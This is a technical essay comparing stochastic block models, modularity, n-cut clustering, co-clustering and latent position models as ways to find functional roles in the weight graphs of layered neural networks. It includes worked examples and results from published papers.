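The basic model assumes that nodes in the same group have about the same number of edges. When they don't, it tends to group nodes by their number of edges. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, fitted two groups to a network of 1,222 political blogs and got one group of well-connected blogs and one of poorly connected blogs. These groups' agreement with the blogs' actual politics was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their degree-corrected model gives each node its own factor θᵢ and sets the expected number of edges between i and j to θᵢθⱼω, where ω depends only on the two nodes' groups. With this model, the agreement rose to 0.72.

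In a weight graph, degree correction puts a unit with many edges and a unit with few in the same group if they divide their edges among the other groups in the same proportions. This is often desirable, but it adds a parameter for every unit. *Inferring modular network structure*, a guide to the graph-tool software package for fitting these models, finds much stronger support for the corrected model on the political blogs and for the uncorrected one on a network of American football games, where the teams all play similar numbers of matches.

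Edges in a trained network also have weights, but the basic block model uses only whether an edge exists. Deleting every edge whose weight is below some threshold can lose groups. *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks* (Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset, 2014) gives an example with four groups, numbered 1 to 4, where each edge's weight is close to the smaller of the numbers of the two groups it connects. Whatever the threshold, a block model can then tell apart at most three groups.

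Their weighted SBM instead gives each pair of groups a distribution of weights, for instance a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. This suits neural networks because it allows negative weights. The two quotation-mark neurons that look alike when the signs of their weights are ignored would have different connection patterns in such a model.

Using the weighted model requires deciding what a zero means. Aicher and colleagues distinguish an absent edge, an edge of weight zero and a pair that nobody observed. In a weight graph, a pruned weight is most naturally an absent edge. Two units in the same layer are a different case, because the architecture rules out an edge between them regardless of training. In an unpruned network, every allowed edge exists, so only the weights carry information. *Multiscale patterns of migration flows in Austria* (2025) uses a nonparametric version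 that first places the edges and then draws weights for those that exist, so edge placement and edge weights provide separate evidence.

If all the weights between two groups are equal, the best-fitting variance is zero and the likelihood is infinite. A search can produce this case by creating two tiny groups with a few equal edges between them. Aicher and colleagues prevent it with a prior on the means and variances.

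The basic model must infer the layers from the connections. *Efficiently inferring community structure in bipartite networks* (Larremore, Clauset and Jacobs, 2014) studies graphs with two types of node and edges only between types. Two adjacent layers form such a graph. Its model forbids groups that mix types, so the missing edges within a type no longer count as evidence. The basic model can in principle find the same groups, but on a network of 297 malaria genes and 806 genetic substrings, only eight of its 2,000 runs ended with unmixed groups. The bipartite model usually found better partitions in less than a third of the time. The restriction extends easily to more than two types, so each layer of a network can be its own type.

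Finally, a unit may have more than one role, which matters if networks spread features over many neurons. Mixed-membership models let a unit belong to several groups to different degrees. *Community detection for networks with unipartite and bipartite structure* (2013) infers overlapping memberships for both types of node in a bipartite graph, and Qing and Wang (2022), in *Bipartite mixed membership distribution-free model*, treat the weighted case. These memberships differ from the probabilities qᵢᵣ above. A membership of 0.5 means that the unit has both patterns of connection, whereas a probability of 0.5 means that we can't tell from the graph which group the unit is in.

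### How many groups

A block model with more groups always fits at least as well, so likelihood alone cannot determine the number of groups. Even a graph generated without groups can appear to have them. In *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, Peixoto (2017) shows that suitable orderings of the nodes in a 5,000-node graph, where every pair has the same chance of an edge, reveal what look like clear blocks. These blocks are present in the graph but arose by chance.

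His remedy is to choose the partition with the shortest description length. Imagine sending the graph to someone in as few bits as possible. One can first send the groups and the number of edges between each pair of groups, and then send whatever is still needed to identify the exact graph:

description length = −log₂ P(groups, edge counts) − log₂ P(graph | groups, edge counts)

Adding groups shortens the description of the graph but lengthens the description of the parameters. On average, random data cannot be compressed, so dividing it into groups does not shorten the total description. *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length* (2023) explains that counting the parameters together with the graph guards against overfitting. Minimizing the total length is also equivalent to picking the most probable partition under a Bayesian model, so choosing a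 code means choosing a prior. A prior that makes every partition equally likely favors partitions with very many groups, because there are more of them. Peixoto therefore spreads the probability evenly over the number of groups first, then over their sizes, and then over the partitions.

For a season of American college football, with teams as nodes and games as edges, the shortest description has ten groups, which closely match the official conferences. When Peixoto rewired the games at random, the shortest description had one group.

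The method can also miss obvious groups. In Peixoto's example, a network consists of 64 separate sets of ten nodes, and every node is connected to all the others in its set. The shortest description merges these sets in pairs, because a table for 64 groups has 2,080 entries and the prior lengthens the description for each entry as if it could take any value. In general, the maximum number of groups this prior can resolve is proportional to the square root of the number of nodes.

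The nested SBM fixes this by treating the groups as nodes of a smaller graph, describing their edge counts with another block model, and repeating the process at higher levels. It separates all 64 sets, and the maximum number of groups it can find grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. The nested version therefore seems the safer default for a wide layer with many small roles.

Modularity has a similar limitation, which *Hierarchical Community Detection in Bipartite Networks* (2026) exploits by varying a resolution parameter to find communities at several scales. For bipartite graphs, the method in *Inferring structure in bipartite networks using the latent blockmodel and exact ICL* (Wyse, Friel and Latouche, 2014) is an alternative that doesn't need Peixoto's code. It uses a related likelihood criterion to search for the number of clusters on both sides at once.

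All this guards against groups that chance could explain. Real groups may still be too weak for any method to find (the detectability limit).

### Why the n-cut cannot reward a role

A group X within a single layer has no internal edges, so W(X, rest) = vol(X) and its term in the n-cut is 1, the maximum. A partition into k such groups therefore has an n-cut of k, the worst possible value.

When no weight lies inside any group, a perfect division of every layer into roles and a random division into the same number of groups both have an n-cut of k, so the n-cut cannot rank them. Modularity can differ between the two, but Q is then minus the sum of the groups' squared shares of volume, so it depends on how heavy the groups are and not on what they connect to.

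A small example shows how this affects a partition. Layer A has two groups of units, a1 and a2, and layer B has three, b1, b2 and b3, with four units in each group. Every unit in b1 reads from every unit in a1, every unit in b2 reads from every unit in a2, and every unit in b3 reads from all of layer A. All edges have weight 1. One might think of b1 and b2 as processing separate inputs and b3 as comparing them.

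There are 64 edges, so the total volume is 128. a1, a2 and b3 have a volume of 32 each, and b1 and b2 have 16 each. The natural division into two clusters puts a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, but it leaves open how to assign b3.

- Suppose two units of b3 go to each side. Each of the four then has four edges that cross, so 16 edges cross in total. Both clusters have volume 64, and the n-cut is 16/64 + 16/64 = 0.5.
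- Suppose b3 stays whole and joins a1 and b1. Its 16 edges to a2 cross. The volumes are 80 and 48, and the n-cut is 16/80 + 16/48 ≈ 0.533.

No partition into two clusters scores below 0.5. The best n-cut therefore splits the four exactly interchangeable units in b3, and only because halving them balances the volumes of the two clusters. All six ways to halve b3 give the same score.

A block model with the five groups fits the graph exactly. It assigns a connection probability of 1 to the four pairs of groups that connect and 0 to all others, so the observed graph has probability 1. A model with enough groups can fit any graph exactly, so description length is a fairer way to compare models. The calculation for the table below uses Peixoto's code for the groups, treats all ways of distributing the 64 edges over pairs of groups as equally likely, and then counts the graphs that remain possible.

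| Partition | n-cut | Q | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 0 out of 1 | 0 | 175 bits |
| Two clusters, b3 halved | 0.50 out of 2 | 0.25 | 181 bits |
| Two clusters, b3 whole | 0.53 out of 2 | 0.22 | 183 bits |
| The two layers | 2 out of 2 | −0.50 | 121 bits |
| The five groups | 5 out of 5 | −0.22 | 104 bits |
| Twenty groups of one | 20 out of 20 | −0.05 | 276 bits |

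The two clusterings with the highest modularity take more bits to describe the network than using no groups. Most of the saving in the five-group description comes from the layers, which were already known. But when the layers are given, as in the bipartite model, the five groups still take only about 60 bits, compared with 91 for undivided layers, so the roles are worth finding even when the architecture is known.

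The example was constructed to favour roles. Without b3, the graph would split into two disconnected modules with an n-cut of 0, and clustering would describe it well. A block model would return four groups where clustering returns two, and the reader would have to identify the modules from its table. Whether trained networks contain many groups like b3 is an empirical question.

### Clustering methods that also find roles

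A defender of clustering has good replies to this. The first concerns the difference between the score and the algorithm. Spectral clustering never compares the n-cuts of partitions, only eigenvector coordinates, which are identical for units with identical connections unless the eigenvalue is 1. In the example, the second eigenvector gives these values:

| b1 | a1 | b3 | a2 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
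| 1.41 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

All five groups have different values, so k-means with five centres on this eigenvector alone would recover them exactly, even though the resulting partition has the worst possible n-cut. With two centres, the four units of b3 lie exactly halfway between the clusters. Any consistent tie-break puts all four on the same side, so the algorithm returns the partition that scores 0.533. This partition does not minimise the n-cut, but it is preferable here to the one that does.

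This reply has limits. The standard recipe for five clusters uses five eigenvectors. This graph's eigenvalues are 0, 0.29, sixteen copies of 1, 1.71 and 2, so three of the five eigenvectors would have eigenvalue 1, where the guarantee fails and the coordinates are largely arbitrary. The algorithm may separate the roles even though separating them cannot improve the n-cut, but not reliably. Choosing the number of clusters, or the best of several runs, by the n-cut will lose the roles again.

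Co-clustering, a stronger alternative, groups the nodes on both sides of a bipartite graph at the same time, according to how they connect. One version scores a partition by the mutual information between the groups at the two ends of a randomly chosen edge. If we pick a random edge in the example and are told only which group its B unit belongs to, how much do we learn about whether the edge comes from a1 or a2?

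- If b3 is a group of its own, 0.50 bits.
- If all of b3 belongs with b1, 0.31 bits.
- If half of b3 belongs with b1 and half with b2, 0.19 bits.

This is the reverse of the n-cut's ranking, and the role comes out on top. It also isn't really an alternative to the block model. Karrer and Newman show that, up to constants, the log-likelihood of the degree-corrected SBM at its best parameters is

Σᵣₛ mᵣₛ log(mᵣₛ / κᵣκₛ)

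where mᵣₛ counts the edges between groups r and s and κᵣ is the total degree of group r. This is the mutual information between the labels at the two ends of an edge, and they point out that information-theoretic co-clustering used the same quantity earlier. A researcher who finds roles with a degree-corrected block model can't claim that clustering would have missed them, unless "clustering" excludes co-clustering.

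A simpler option is to compare units by their neighbours. In the example, each unit in layer B has a row of eight zeros and ones, one for each unit in layer A. There are three different rows, so k-means on the rows can separate b1, b2 and b3 without a probability model. On real weights the rows would be noisy, and a few units with very large weights could dominate the distances.

How the shared neighbours are used matters a great deal, though. A common procedure is to build a new graph on one layer, with edges weighted by the number of shared neighbours, and look for dense modules. This fails again in the example. Units in b3 share four neighbours with units in b1 and four with units in b2. Dividing the new graph into the three roles gives a modularity of 0.05, and merging b3 with b1 raises it to 0.09.

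Larremore and colleagues tested nearly the same pattern. They generated networks with 300 nodes of one type, in three groups, and 700 of the other, in two groups of 350. Two of the three groups each connected to one of the large groups, and the third connected to both. Half the nodes in each group had twice the degree of the others. The researchers then mixed in random edges and checked how well each method recovered the two large groups. The degree-corrected bipartite model began to recover them once planted structure made up about a third of the mixture. Block models fitted to the shared-neighbour graph did not recover them at all, with or without degree correction. Modularity maximisation on that graph was moderately accurate but erratic.

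This case is deliberately hard for shared-neighbour graphs. In an easier one, with four separate pairs of groups, every approach worked. The test also scored only the counterparts of a1 and a2, so it doesn't directly show that the bipartite model isolates a group like b3. I find it most telling that modularity did better than a likelihood fit on the shared-neighbour graph.

 

### Modularity as a restricted block model

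Maximising modularity is itself a likelihood fit, which makes that result less surprising. Newman (2016) proves this in *Community detection in networks* for a restricted version of the degree-corrected SBM. In the full model, the expected number of edges between units i and j is (dᵢdⱼ/2m)·ω, with a separate ω for every pair of groups. The restricted version, called the planted partition model, has only two values of ω, ω_in for units in the same group and ω_out for units in different groups.

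Up to constants, the log-likelihood of the full model is

log P = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ log ω − (dᵢdⱼ/2m)·ω)

With only two values of ω, putting i and j in the same group instead of different groups changes their term by

Aᵢⱼ · log(ω_in/ω_out) − (dᵢdⱼ/2m) · (ω_in − ω_out)

Adding this up over all pairs in the same group and taking out the factor log(ω_in/ω_out) gives

log P = ½ log(ω_in/ω_out) · Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − γ·dᵢdⱼ/2m) · [i and j are in the same group] + constant

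γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (log ω_in − log ω_out)

The sum is modularity, except for the factor γ, which controls how large the groups tend to be. So for known values of ω_in and ω_out, the partition with the highest modularity at this γ is also the most likely one. Ordinary modularity sets γ to 1, which is usually wrong. Newman's estimates for eight well-known networks range from 0.59 to 3.63. *Relating modularity maximization and stochastic block models in multilayer networks* (2018) extends the result to networks with several layers of relations.

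Among partitions into k equally heavy groups, a lower n-cut means higher modularity, whatever the value of γ. Minimising the n-cut over these partitions therefore gives the same result as maximising the likelihood of the planted partition model with ω_in above ω_out. Searching for a low n-cut is thus roughly equivalent to fitting a block model that assumes every group is denser inside than outside, all groups are equally dense, and every pair of groups has the same rate of connection.

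The equivalence also covers disassortative graphs. If ω_out is larger than ω_in, the factor in front of the sum is negative, and the most likely partition is the one with the lowest modularity. In the layered example, that partition is the division into two layers, with a modularity of −0.50, compared with −0.22 for the five groups. Representing that b1 receives input from a1 and not from a2 requires the full table, because the restricted model has a single rate for all pairs of different groups.

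For trained networks, a method's assumptions about structure therefore matter more than whether it uses a likelihood or clustering. Co-clustering and the bipartite SBM can both find b3 because they let every pair of groups have its own rate of connection. The n-cut, modularity and the planted partition model don't allow this, so they can't find it. A likelihood does have practical advantages, such as a principled way to choose the number of groups and to compare different models of the same weights. But if a block model finds a functional module that spectral clustering on the n-cut missed, the improvement may be due entirely to the block model's full table of connection rates. Co-clustering the same weights is the quickest way to check.

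## Latent positions and latent attributes

A block model treats all members of a group as interchangeable. Models with latent positions or attributes describe each node individually, so two nodes can be partly alike, or alike in one respect and different in another. Whether such a model can find role groups depends mostly on the formula that turns two nodes' descriptions into the probability of an edge between them.

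### Distance in a hidden space

Hoff, Raftery and Handcock (2002), in *Latent Space Approaches to Social Network Analysis*, gave each person in a social network a position z in an unobserved "social space" and set

log-odds of an edge between i and j = α − |zᵢ − zⱼ|

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero when p is one half, so two people at distance α have an even chance of a tie, and closer pairs have a higher chance. Given the positions, ties are independent.

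Distances obey the triangle inequality, which makes the model transitive. If i is close to j and j is close to k, then i can't be very far from k, so two nodes that are both linked to a third are probably linked to each other.

Hoff and colleagues tested the model on 18 monks who had each reported which of the others they liked. A two-dimensional map with 34 parameters reached a log-likelihood of −66.0, compared with −82.1 for an earlier block model that had 37 parameters and took the monks' factions as given. A three-dimensional map fits as well as any symmetric model can. Its remaining error comes from 26 pairs in which only one monk liked the other. Distance is the same in both directions, so the model can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half. In a trained network every connection runs one way, so a distance model can only describe the undirected version of the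 graph.

Handcock, Raftery and Tantrum (2007) added clusters to the latent-space model in *Model-based clustering for social networks*. They modeled the positions as coming from a mixture of distributions, one for each cluster, and estimated positions and clusters together. A cluster is a set of nodes that are close to one another in the hidden space, and since close nodes tend to connect, it is normally a dense module.

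### Homophily and stochastic equivalence

Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to connect, which produces dense modules. Two nodes are stochastically equivalent if they have the same probability of connecting to every other node. Stochastically equivalent nodes form a role group, whether or not they connect to each other. O'Malley and Onnela (2014), in *Topics in Social Network Analysis and Network Science*, describe the opposite extreme from homophily, a bipartite network in which all ties run between different types of node. Two adjacent layers of a neural network have this structure.

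Hoff (2008) points out in *Modeling homophily and stochastic equivalence in symmetric relational data* that, in a distance model, a strong tie means two nodes are close, and close nodes have similar ties to everyone else. But in a plain layered network, two connected units are in adjacent layers and have no neighbours in common.

Suppose two groups of n units each connect completely to the other group and not at all within themselves. A distance model then has to put every unit closer to the other group than to its own. However the points are arranged, and in any number of dimensions,

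mean squared distance between groups ≥ (1 − 1/n) · mean squared distance within groups

The typical distance between groups can be at most 13% shorter than the typical distance within them for groups of four, and at most 0.5% shorter for groups of 100. A perfect fit also needs every pair to be in the right order, and Hoff notes that this takes a number of dimensions on the order of the group sizes. With few dimensions, a distance model shares the n-cut's bias towards putting connected units together.

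This bias depends on treating the absence of edges within a layer as evidence. If the model is fitted without the pairs that the architecture prevents from connecting, units in one layer can share a position without making the fit worse. The five-group example from the previous section then fits on a line, in the order b1, a1, b3, a2, b2. A weaker bias remains. If two units read from the same source and one of them also reads from a second source, the model places the other unit fairly near the second source, even if that unit doesn't read from it.

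### The eigenmodel

Hoff's alternative gives each node a vector u of K hidden characteristics and each characteristic a weight λ, which can be negative:

score(i, j) = uᵢᵀΛuⱼ = Σₖ λₖuᵢₖuⱼₖ

Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λs. The probability of an edge is Φ(μ + score), where μ sets the overall density of the graph and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Nodes with similar values of characteristic k tend to connect if λₖ is positive, while nodes with opposite values tend to connect if it is negative. The shop needs only one characteristic, with a value of +1 for assistants and −1 for customers. If λ is −1, the score is −1 within each group and +1 between them.

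Hoff proves that the eigenmodel can represent whatever the other two models can, in a sense that differs slightly between them:

1. **Block models.** With K groups, the table of scores for all pairs of nodes has at most K different rows, so its rank is at most K. Any symmetric table of rank K can be written as UΛUᵀ with K characteristics. Every block model with K groups is therefore an eigenmodel with K dimensions. The reverse fails, because an eigenmodel can give every node a different row, and a block model would need a separate group for each.
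2. **Distance models, up to ordering.** Take positions z in K dimensions and add one coordinate to each so that all points lie on a sphere of very large radius r. The inner product of two points is then approximately r² − |zᵢ − zⱼ|²/2, which is higher for closer pairs. An eigenmodel with K + 1 dimensions can therefore rank all pairs in the same order as the distance model. This construction uses only positive λs.
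3. **Distance models cannot do the same in return.** Let one node have u = 1 and all others u = r, with r below 1 and λ = 1. The first node's score with each other node is r, and the others' scores with one another are r², which is lower. A distance model must then place all the others equally far from the first node but further from one another. On a line there is room for two such nodes, and in a plane for five. Whatever the number of dimensions, enough nodes will exceed it.

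The second result is weaker than the first. With ordered data, such as counts, the model has several adjustable thresholds that can compensate for a change of scale. With binary edges it has only one, so the two models rank pairs in the same order by how likely they are to connect but may assign them different probabilities.

Hoff compared the models on three networks. He hid a fifth of the pairs of nodes at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden pairs. The table gives the results for five dimensions or five groups. Each number is the chance that a pair with an edge gets a higher prediction than a pair without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

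| Network | Distance model | Block model | Eigenmodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships among 247 school students | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring words in the first chapter of Genesis | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Binding between 230 proteins | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The friendship network is transitive, so a distance model suits it. In the word network, a noun may appear next to two different verbs, but the verbs don't appear next to each other, so a block model fits better. The protein network has both patterns. Some proteins are hubs, whose partners don't bind to one another and mostly bind to only one hub, so a block model needs two groups for every hub. The core of the network also has many triangles. A layered neural network has no triangles, so it resembles the word network more than the friendship network.

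A model that can represent a pattern may still fail to find it. Sosa and Buitrago (2020), in *A Review of Latent Space Models for Social Networks*, repeated the comparison on 21 networks, including the words from Genesis. The eigenmodel scored at most 0.79 on the words and the block model 0.82, even though every block model is also an eigenmodel. They used only whether two words were neighbours, while Hoff used how often they were, and the priors also differed. Adding dimensions could also hurt. On a network of jazz musicians, the eigenmodel's score fell from 0.94 with four dimensions to 0.88 with eight. They conclude that no model is best overall. By a criterion that penalises flexibility, the eigenmodel came first on 11 networks, the distance model on 10 and the block model on none. The eigenmodel came first by this criterion even on Genesis, where it had predicted hidden pairs less well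 than the block model, so the choice of test can change which model ranks first.

### Dot products and layered networks

The random dot product graph is simpler still. It uses the inner product of two positions directly as the probability of an edge:

pᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

*Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a simple way to keep all these values between 0 and 1, which is to require every position to have nonnegative coordinates and length at most 1. The direction of a node's position determines which nodes it tends to connect to, and the length determines how many edges it has.

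This model favours dense groups too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (xᵢ · xⱼ)² is never more than (xᵢ · xᵢ)(xⱼ · xⱼ). If all members of a group share a position, the inner product of that position with itself is the density of edges inside the group. So for any two groups,

(density between them)² ≤ (density inside the first) · (density inside the second)

Two groups without internal edges therefore can't connect to each other at all, which rules out the shop and every pair of layers.

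Rubin-Delanchy, Priebe and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding*, remove the restriction by splitting each position into two parts and subtracting:

pᵢⱼ = xᵢ⁺ · xⱼ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ · xⱼ⁻

In the generalised random dot product graph, similarity in the first part of two nodes' latent positions makes an edge between them more likely, and similarity in the second part makes it less likely. This model is the eigenmodel with rescaled axes and without Φ. *Signal Recovery from Random Dot-Product Graphs Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that it gives disassortative block models when each part has one dimension.

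To estimate the positions, one computes the eigenvectors of the table of edges, keeps those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and scales each by the square root of that absolute value. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues give the first part of each position, and those with negative eigenvalues give the second.

Negative eigenvalues are unavoidable in a plain layered network. If an eigenvector of the network's weight graph has eigenvalue λ, flipping the signs of its entries in every second layer gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ. Exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues are therefore negative, and the plain dot product model can use only the positive half. For two layers, its least-squares fit predicts every real connection at half its strength. It also predicts connections within the layers, where none can exist, and their total squared strength equals that of the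 connections it predicts between the layers.

Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues show the practical effect on a computer network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most of its traffic runs between clients and servers, and five minutes of communications contained no triangles. They fitted both models in ten dimensions and predicted which new pairs of computers would communicate in the next five minutes, and the generalised model did far better. This is only one network, and they say they chose ten dimensions arbitrarily, but a client–server network is closer to a layered network than most social networks are.

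They also observe that distance models, modularity and the standard tutorial on spectral clustering all implicitly rule out disassortative patterns. Spectral clustering is easily fixed by taking eigenvectors from both ends of the spectrum. An earlier proof that spectral clustering recovers the groups of a block model needed this change. A latent model with negative eigenvalues should therefore have to beat this version of spectral clustering too.

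For directed graphs, each node can have two positions, one for sending and one for receiving. *Intensity Dot Product Graphs* (2026) defines the probability of an edge from i to j as

pᵢ→ⱼ = xᵢ · yⱼ

where xᵢ is the sending position of i and yⱼ the receiving position of j. Hoff suggests a similar form for his model, based on the singular value decomposition, which factors a rectangular table such as a weight matrix. In a neural network, y describes what a unit reads and x describes where its output goes. This is also the exact form of many connections in a transformer.

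The bias towards dense groups disappears here without negative eigenvalues. Units in the same layer can have identical sending positions without being likely to connect, because the model never multiplies two sending positions together. If two hidden units receive the same inputs but send their outputs to entirely different places, the model can also give them similar receiving positions and different sending positions. An undirected graph loses this distinction.

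### Several attributes at once

Kim and Leskovec (2010), in *Multiplicative Attribute Graph Model of Real-World Networks*, describe each node by several categorical attributes, which one can think of as its answers to multiple-choice questions. Each attribute l has a table Θₗ with an affinity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. The probability of an edge is the product over all L attributes:

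pᵢⱼ = Πₗ Θₗ[aᵢₗ, aⱼₗ]

Here aᵢₗ is node i's answer to question l, which picks the row of the table, and node j's answer picks the column. The tables can be asymmetric, so the model can represent direction. In *Modeling Social Networks with Node Attributes using the Multiplicative Attribute Graph Model* (Kim and Leskovec, 2011), they illustrate three kinds of table for yes-or-no attributes:

| Kind of attribute | Both 0 | One 0, one 1 | Both 1 |
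|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Heterophily | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Core and periphery | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One network can combine all three. For example, a network might have one homophily attribute and one heterophily attribute from this table. Two nodes that share a 0 on the first attribute and differ on the second connect with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they share a 0 on both attributes, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

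The attribute model is formally a block model with one group for each combination of attribute values and a very restricted table of connection probabilities. Eleven yes-or-no attributes define 2,048 groups. An unrestricted directed block model would need about 4.2 million connection probabilities for these groups, while the attribute model needs 44 affinities. For a neural network, one attribute could be the layer, with affinities near zero for layers that aren't adjacent, and the others could describe roles.

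Kim and Leskovec fit the model with variational expectation-maximisation. They add a penalty when two attributes carry the same information, because the search could otherwise find the same attribute twice. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, but these usually fit about equally well.

They fitted 11 attributes to a network of 4,096 LinkedIn members and found that six showed homophily, four showed core-periphery structure, and one showed heterophily. They suggest that the heterophilous attribute separates job seekers from recruiters, or employees from employers. This is plausible, but they didn't check it against what the members actually did.

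Another of their experiments modeled friendships among 457 students, for whom they knew more than 70 real attributes, such as school year and grades. A model with seven real attributes, each chosen to improve the fit as much as possible, had a log-likelihood of −12,161. A model with seven latent attributes reached −9,154. Much of this advantage arises because the latent model has about 3,200 adjustable attribute values, and the comparison didn't use held-out edges. Still, the result means that the attributes that best explain a graph need not be ones that anybody has a name for. A latent attribute of neurons could likewise fit the weights very well without matching any identifiable computation.

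Multiplying affinities also means the model may not suit neurons that have several functions. No affinity exceeds 1, so each extra attribute can only lower the probability of an edge, and one bad mismatch can rule it out. Yet one would expect a connection between two neurons that work together on one feature, even if they are unrelated on ten others. Dot products suit this case better because they add the contributions of different dimensions.

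### What positions add to groups

The main gain is that a node can belong partly to several groups. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues prove that the generalised dot product is essentially the only formula in which averaging positions also averages connection probabilities. In their model, nodes that belong wholly to one group share a point. A node halfway between two of these points connects to every other node with the average of the two groups' probabilities. The mixed-membership block model is the special case in which all nodes lie within the shape whose corners are these points, and the ordinary block model puts every node at a corner.

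Distances don't have this property. Suppose α is 2 and two groups are 10 units apart. Members of the same group connect with probability 0.88, and members of different groups connect with probability 0.0003. A node with half of each group's pattern should therefore connect to members of either group with probability 0.44, but a node midway between the groups is 5 units from each and connects with probability only 0.05. A neuron that belongs to two modules would have a low probability of connecting to either if it were placed midway between them.

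But a neuron with two jobs may do both fully. It would then have the connections of both groups rather than their average, so its position would be the sum of the two groups' positions. The dot product model allows this as long as all probabilities stay valid. In the five-group example, b3's receiving position is the sum of those of b1 and b2. The fit can show this relationship, which a block model's group labels can't. But b3's connections would be the same whether it does both of the other groups' jobs or a third job of its own, so the fit can't be used to distinguish these cases.

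A node's position can also represent separately how many edges it has and which nodes it tends to connect to. *Spectral clustering under degree heterogeneity* (2021) explains that the degree-corrected block model is another special case of the generalised dot product graph. In this model, nodes in the same group lie in the same direction from the origin, and their distance from it depends on how many edges they have.

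*Perfect Spectral Clustering with Discrete Covariates* (2022) notes that any undirected network with independent edges can be represented as a generalised dot product graph. A good fit is therefore informative about the network only if it uses a small number of dimensions.

### What positions cost

The data determine positions only up to certain transformations. In a distance model, rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map leaves every distance, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Hoff and colleagues deal with this by moving every sampled map as close as possible to a fixed reference map, a procedure called Procrustes alignment. The ambiguity mostly affects plotting and averaging, since any clustering based on distances gives the same answer however the map is rotated, reflected or shifted.

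Other ambiguities remain after the alignment. Hoff and colleagues found two planar maps that perfectly fit the marriages among 15 families of Renaissance Florence. The second map has two branches of the network rotated around the Medici, which changes the distances between families that never intermarried. Sampling found both maps, whereas a single best fit would have shown only one.

In the generalised dot product graph, the problem affects clustering directly. The model's probabilities stay the same under ordinary rotations within each part of the position, but also under transformations that mix the two parts and change distances. Consider three units whose positions have one positive and one negative dimension:

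| Unit | Position | Equivalent position |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.7, 0) | (0.875, 0.525) |
| Q | (0.8, 0.1) | (1.075, 0.725) |
| R | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.925, 0.475) |

Both sets of positions give the same probability for every pair. For P and Q, for instance, 0.7 × 0.8 − 0 × 0.1 = 0.56, and 0.875 × 1.075 − 0.525 × 0.725 = 0.56. But P is equally far from Q and R in the first set, and four times as far from Q as from R in the second. K-means with two clusters would group P with R in the second set, and P with Q after the opposite transformation. No amount of edge data could show which grouping is right.

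One response is to choose a standard set of positions. *Hypothesis Testing for Equality of Latent Positions in Random Graphs* (2021) shows that the positions computed from eigenvectors are the smallest ones that give the same probabilities, and that they are unique up to ordinary rotation. K-means then gives a reproducible answer, but choosing the smallest positions doesn't make the distances between them more meaningful. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues prefer to replace k-means with a mixture of normal distributions, whose clusters can have any elliptical shape. The transformations turn ellipses into other ellipses without changing their areas, so the best-fitting clusters stay the same. Their theory also predicts elliptical clusters when the graph comes from a block model, which is a second reason to avoid k-means.

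Separate sending and receiving positions are even less constrained. One can apply any invertible linear transformation to all the sending positions and undo its effect in the receiving positions, for instance by doubling a coordinate of every x and halving the same coordinate of every y. If one fits each weight matrix of a deep network separately, a hidden unit gets its receiving position from one matrix and its sending position from the next. These positions are in unrelated coordinates, so one can't compare them directly.

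Finally, most of these models estimate positions, and someone has to group the points into modules afterwards. The result depends on the clustering method, the number of clusters and the number of dimensions. The clustered distance model estimates groups and positions together, but it brings back the bias towards dense groups. In other networks, the points may not form clear groups at all. When Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues mapped about 12,000 computers at Los Alamos, the positions closely matched the kind of service each computer mostly used. But the points formed neither a few clean clusters nor a simple shape with pure groups at its corners. Dividing them into modules would have lost much of the information in their positions.

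## Fits to small trained networks and to brain wiring

The closest thing to a direct test of latent models on trained networks is a series of papers from NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) starts from the observation that a layered network is disassortative, meaning that units connect mainly to units outside their own group. Almost every method for finding communities assumes the opposite, so the paper adapts the mixture model that had separated adjectives from nouns in *David Copperfield*.

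### One mixture model per layer

They trained each network with an L1 penalty, then replaced every weight with 1 if its absolute value reached a threshold ξ and with 0 otherwise, and removed units that had no connections left. For a given layer, write Aᵢₖ for the connection from unit i in the layer before to unit k, and Bₖⱼ for the connection from unit k to unit j in the layer after. Each group r has these parameters:

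- πᵣ, the group's share of the units in the layer
- τᵣᵢ, the probability that a connection into the group comes from unit i
- τ′ᵣⱼ, the probability that a connection out of the group goes to unit j

The probability that unit k belongs to group r has the same form as in the original model, with a second product for the connections on the other side:

qₖᵣ = πᵣ ∏ᵢ τᵣᵢ^Aᵢₖ ∏ⱼ τ′ᵣⱼ^Bₖⱼ / (the same expression summed over all groups)

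Expectation-maximisation alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the parameters:

πᵣ = the average of qₖᵣ over all units k in the layer

τᵣᵢ = Σₖ qₖᵣAᵢₖ / (the same sum added up over all i)

τ′ᵣⱼ = Σₖ qₖᵣBₖⱼ / (the same sum added up over all j)

τᵣᵢ is the share of the group's incoming connections that come from unit i, with each member weighted by its probability of membership. The researchers ran the procedure ten times per layer from random starting values, kept the run with the highest expected log-likelihood, and put each unit in its most probable group.

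They had to choose the number of groups beforehand. Because they fitted each layer separately, no group spans two layers. To simplify their picture of the whole network, they drew a "bundle" between two groups in adjacent layers if enough of the possible connections between them (for instance, 30%) existed.

In this model, two units count as alike only if they tend to connect to the same individual units, whereas an ordinary block model requires only that they tend to connect to the same groups.

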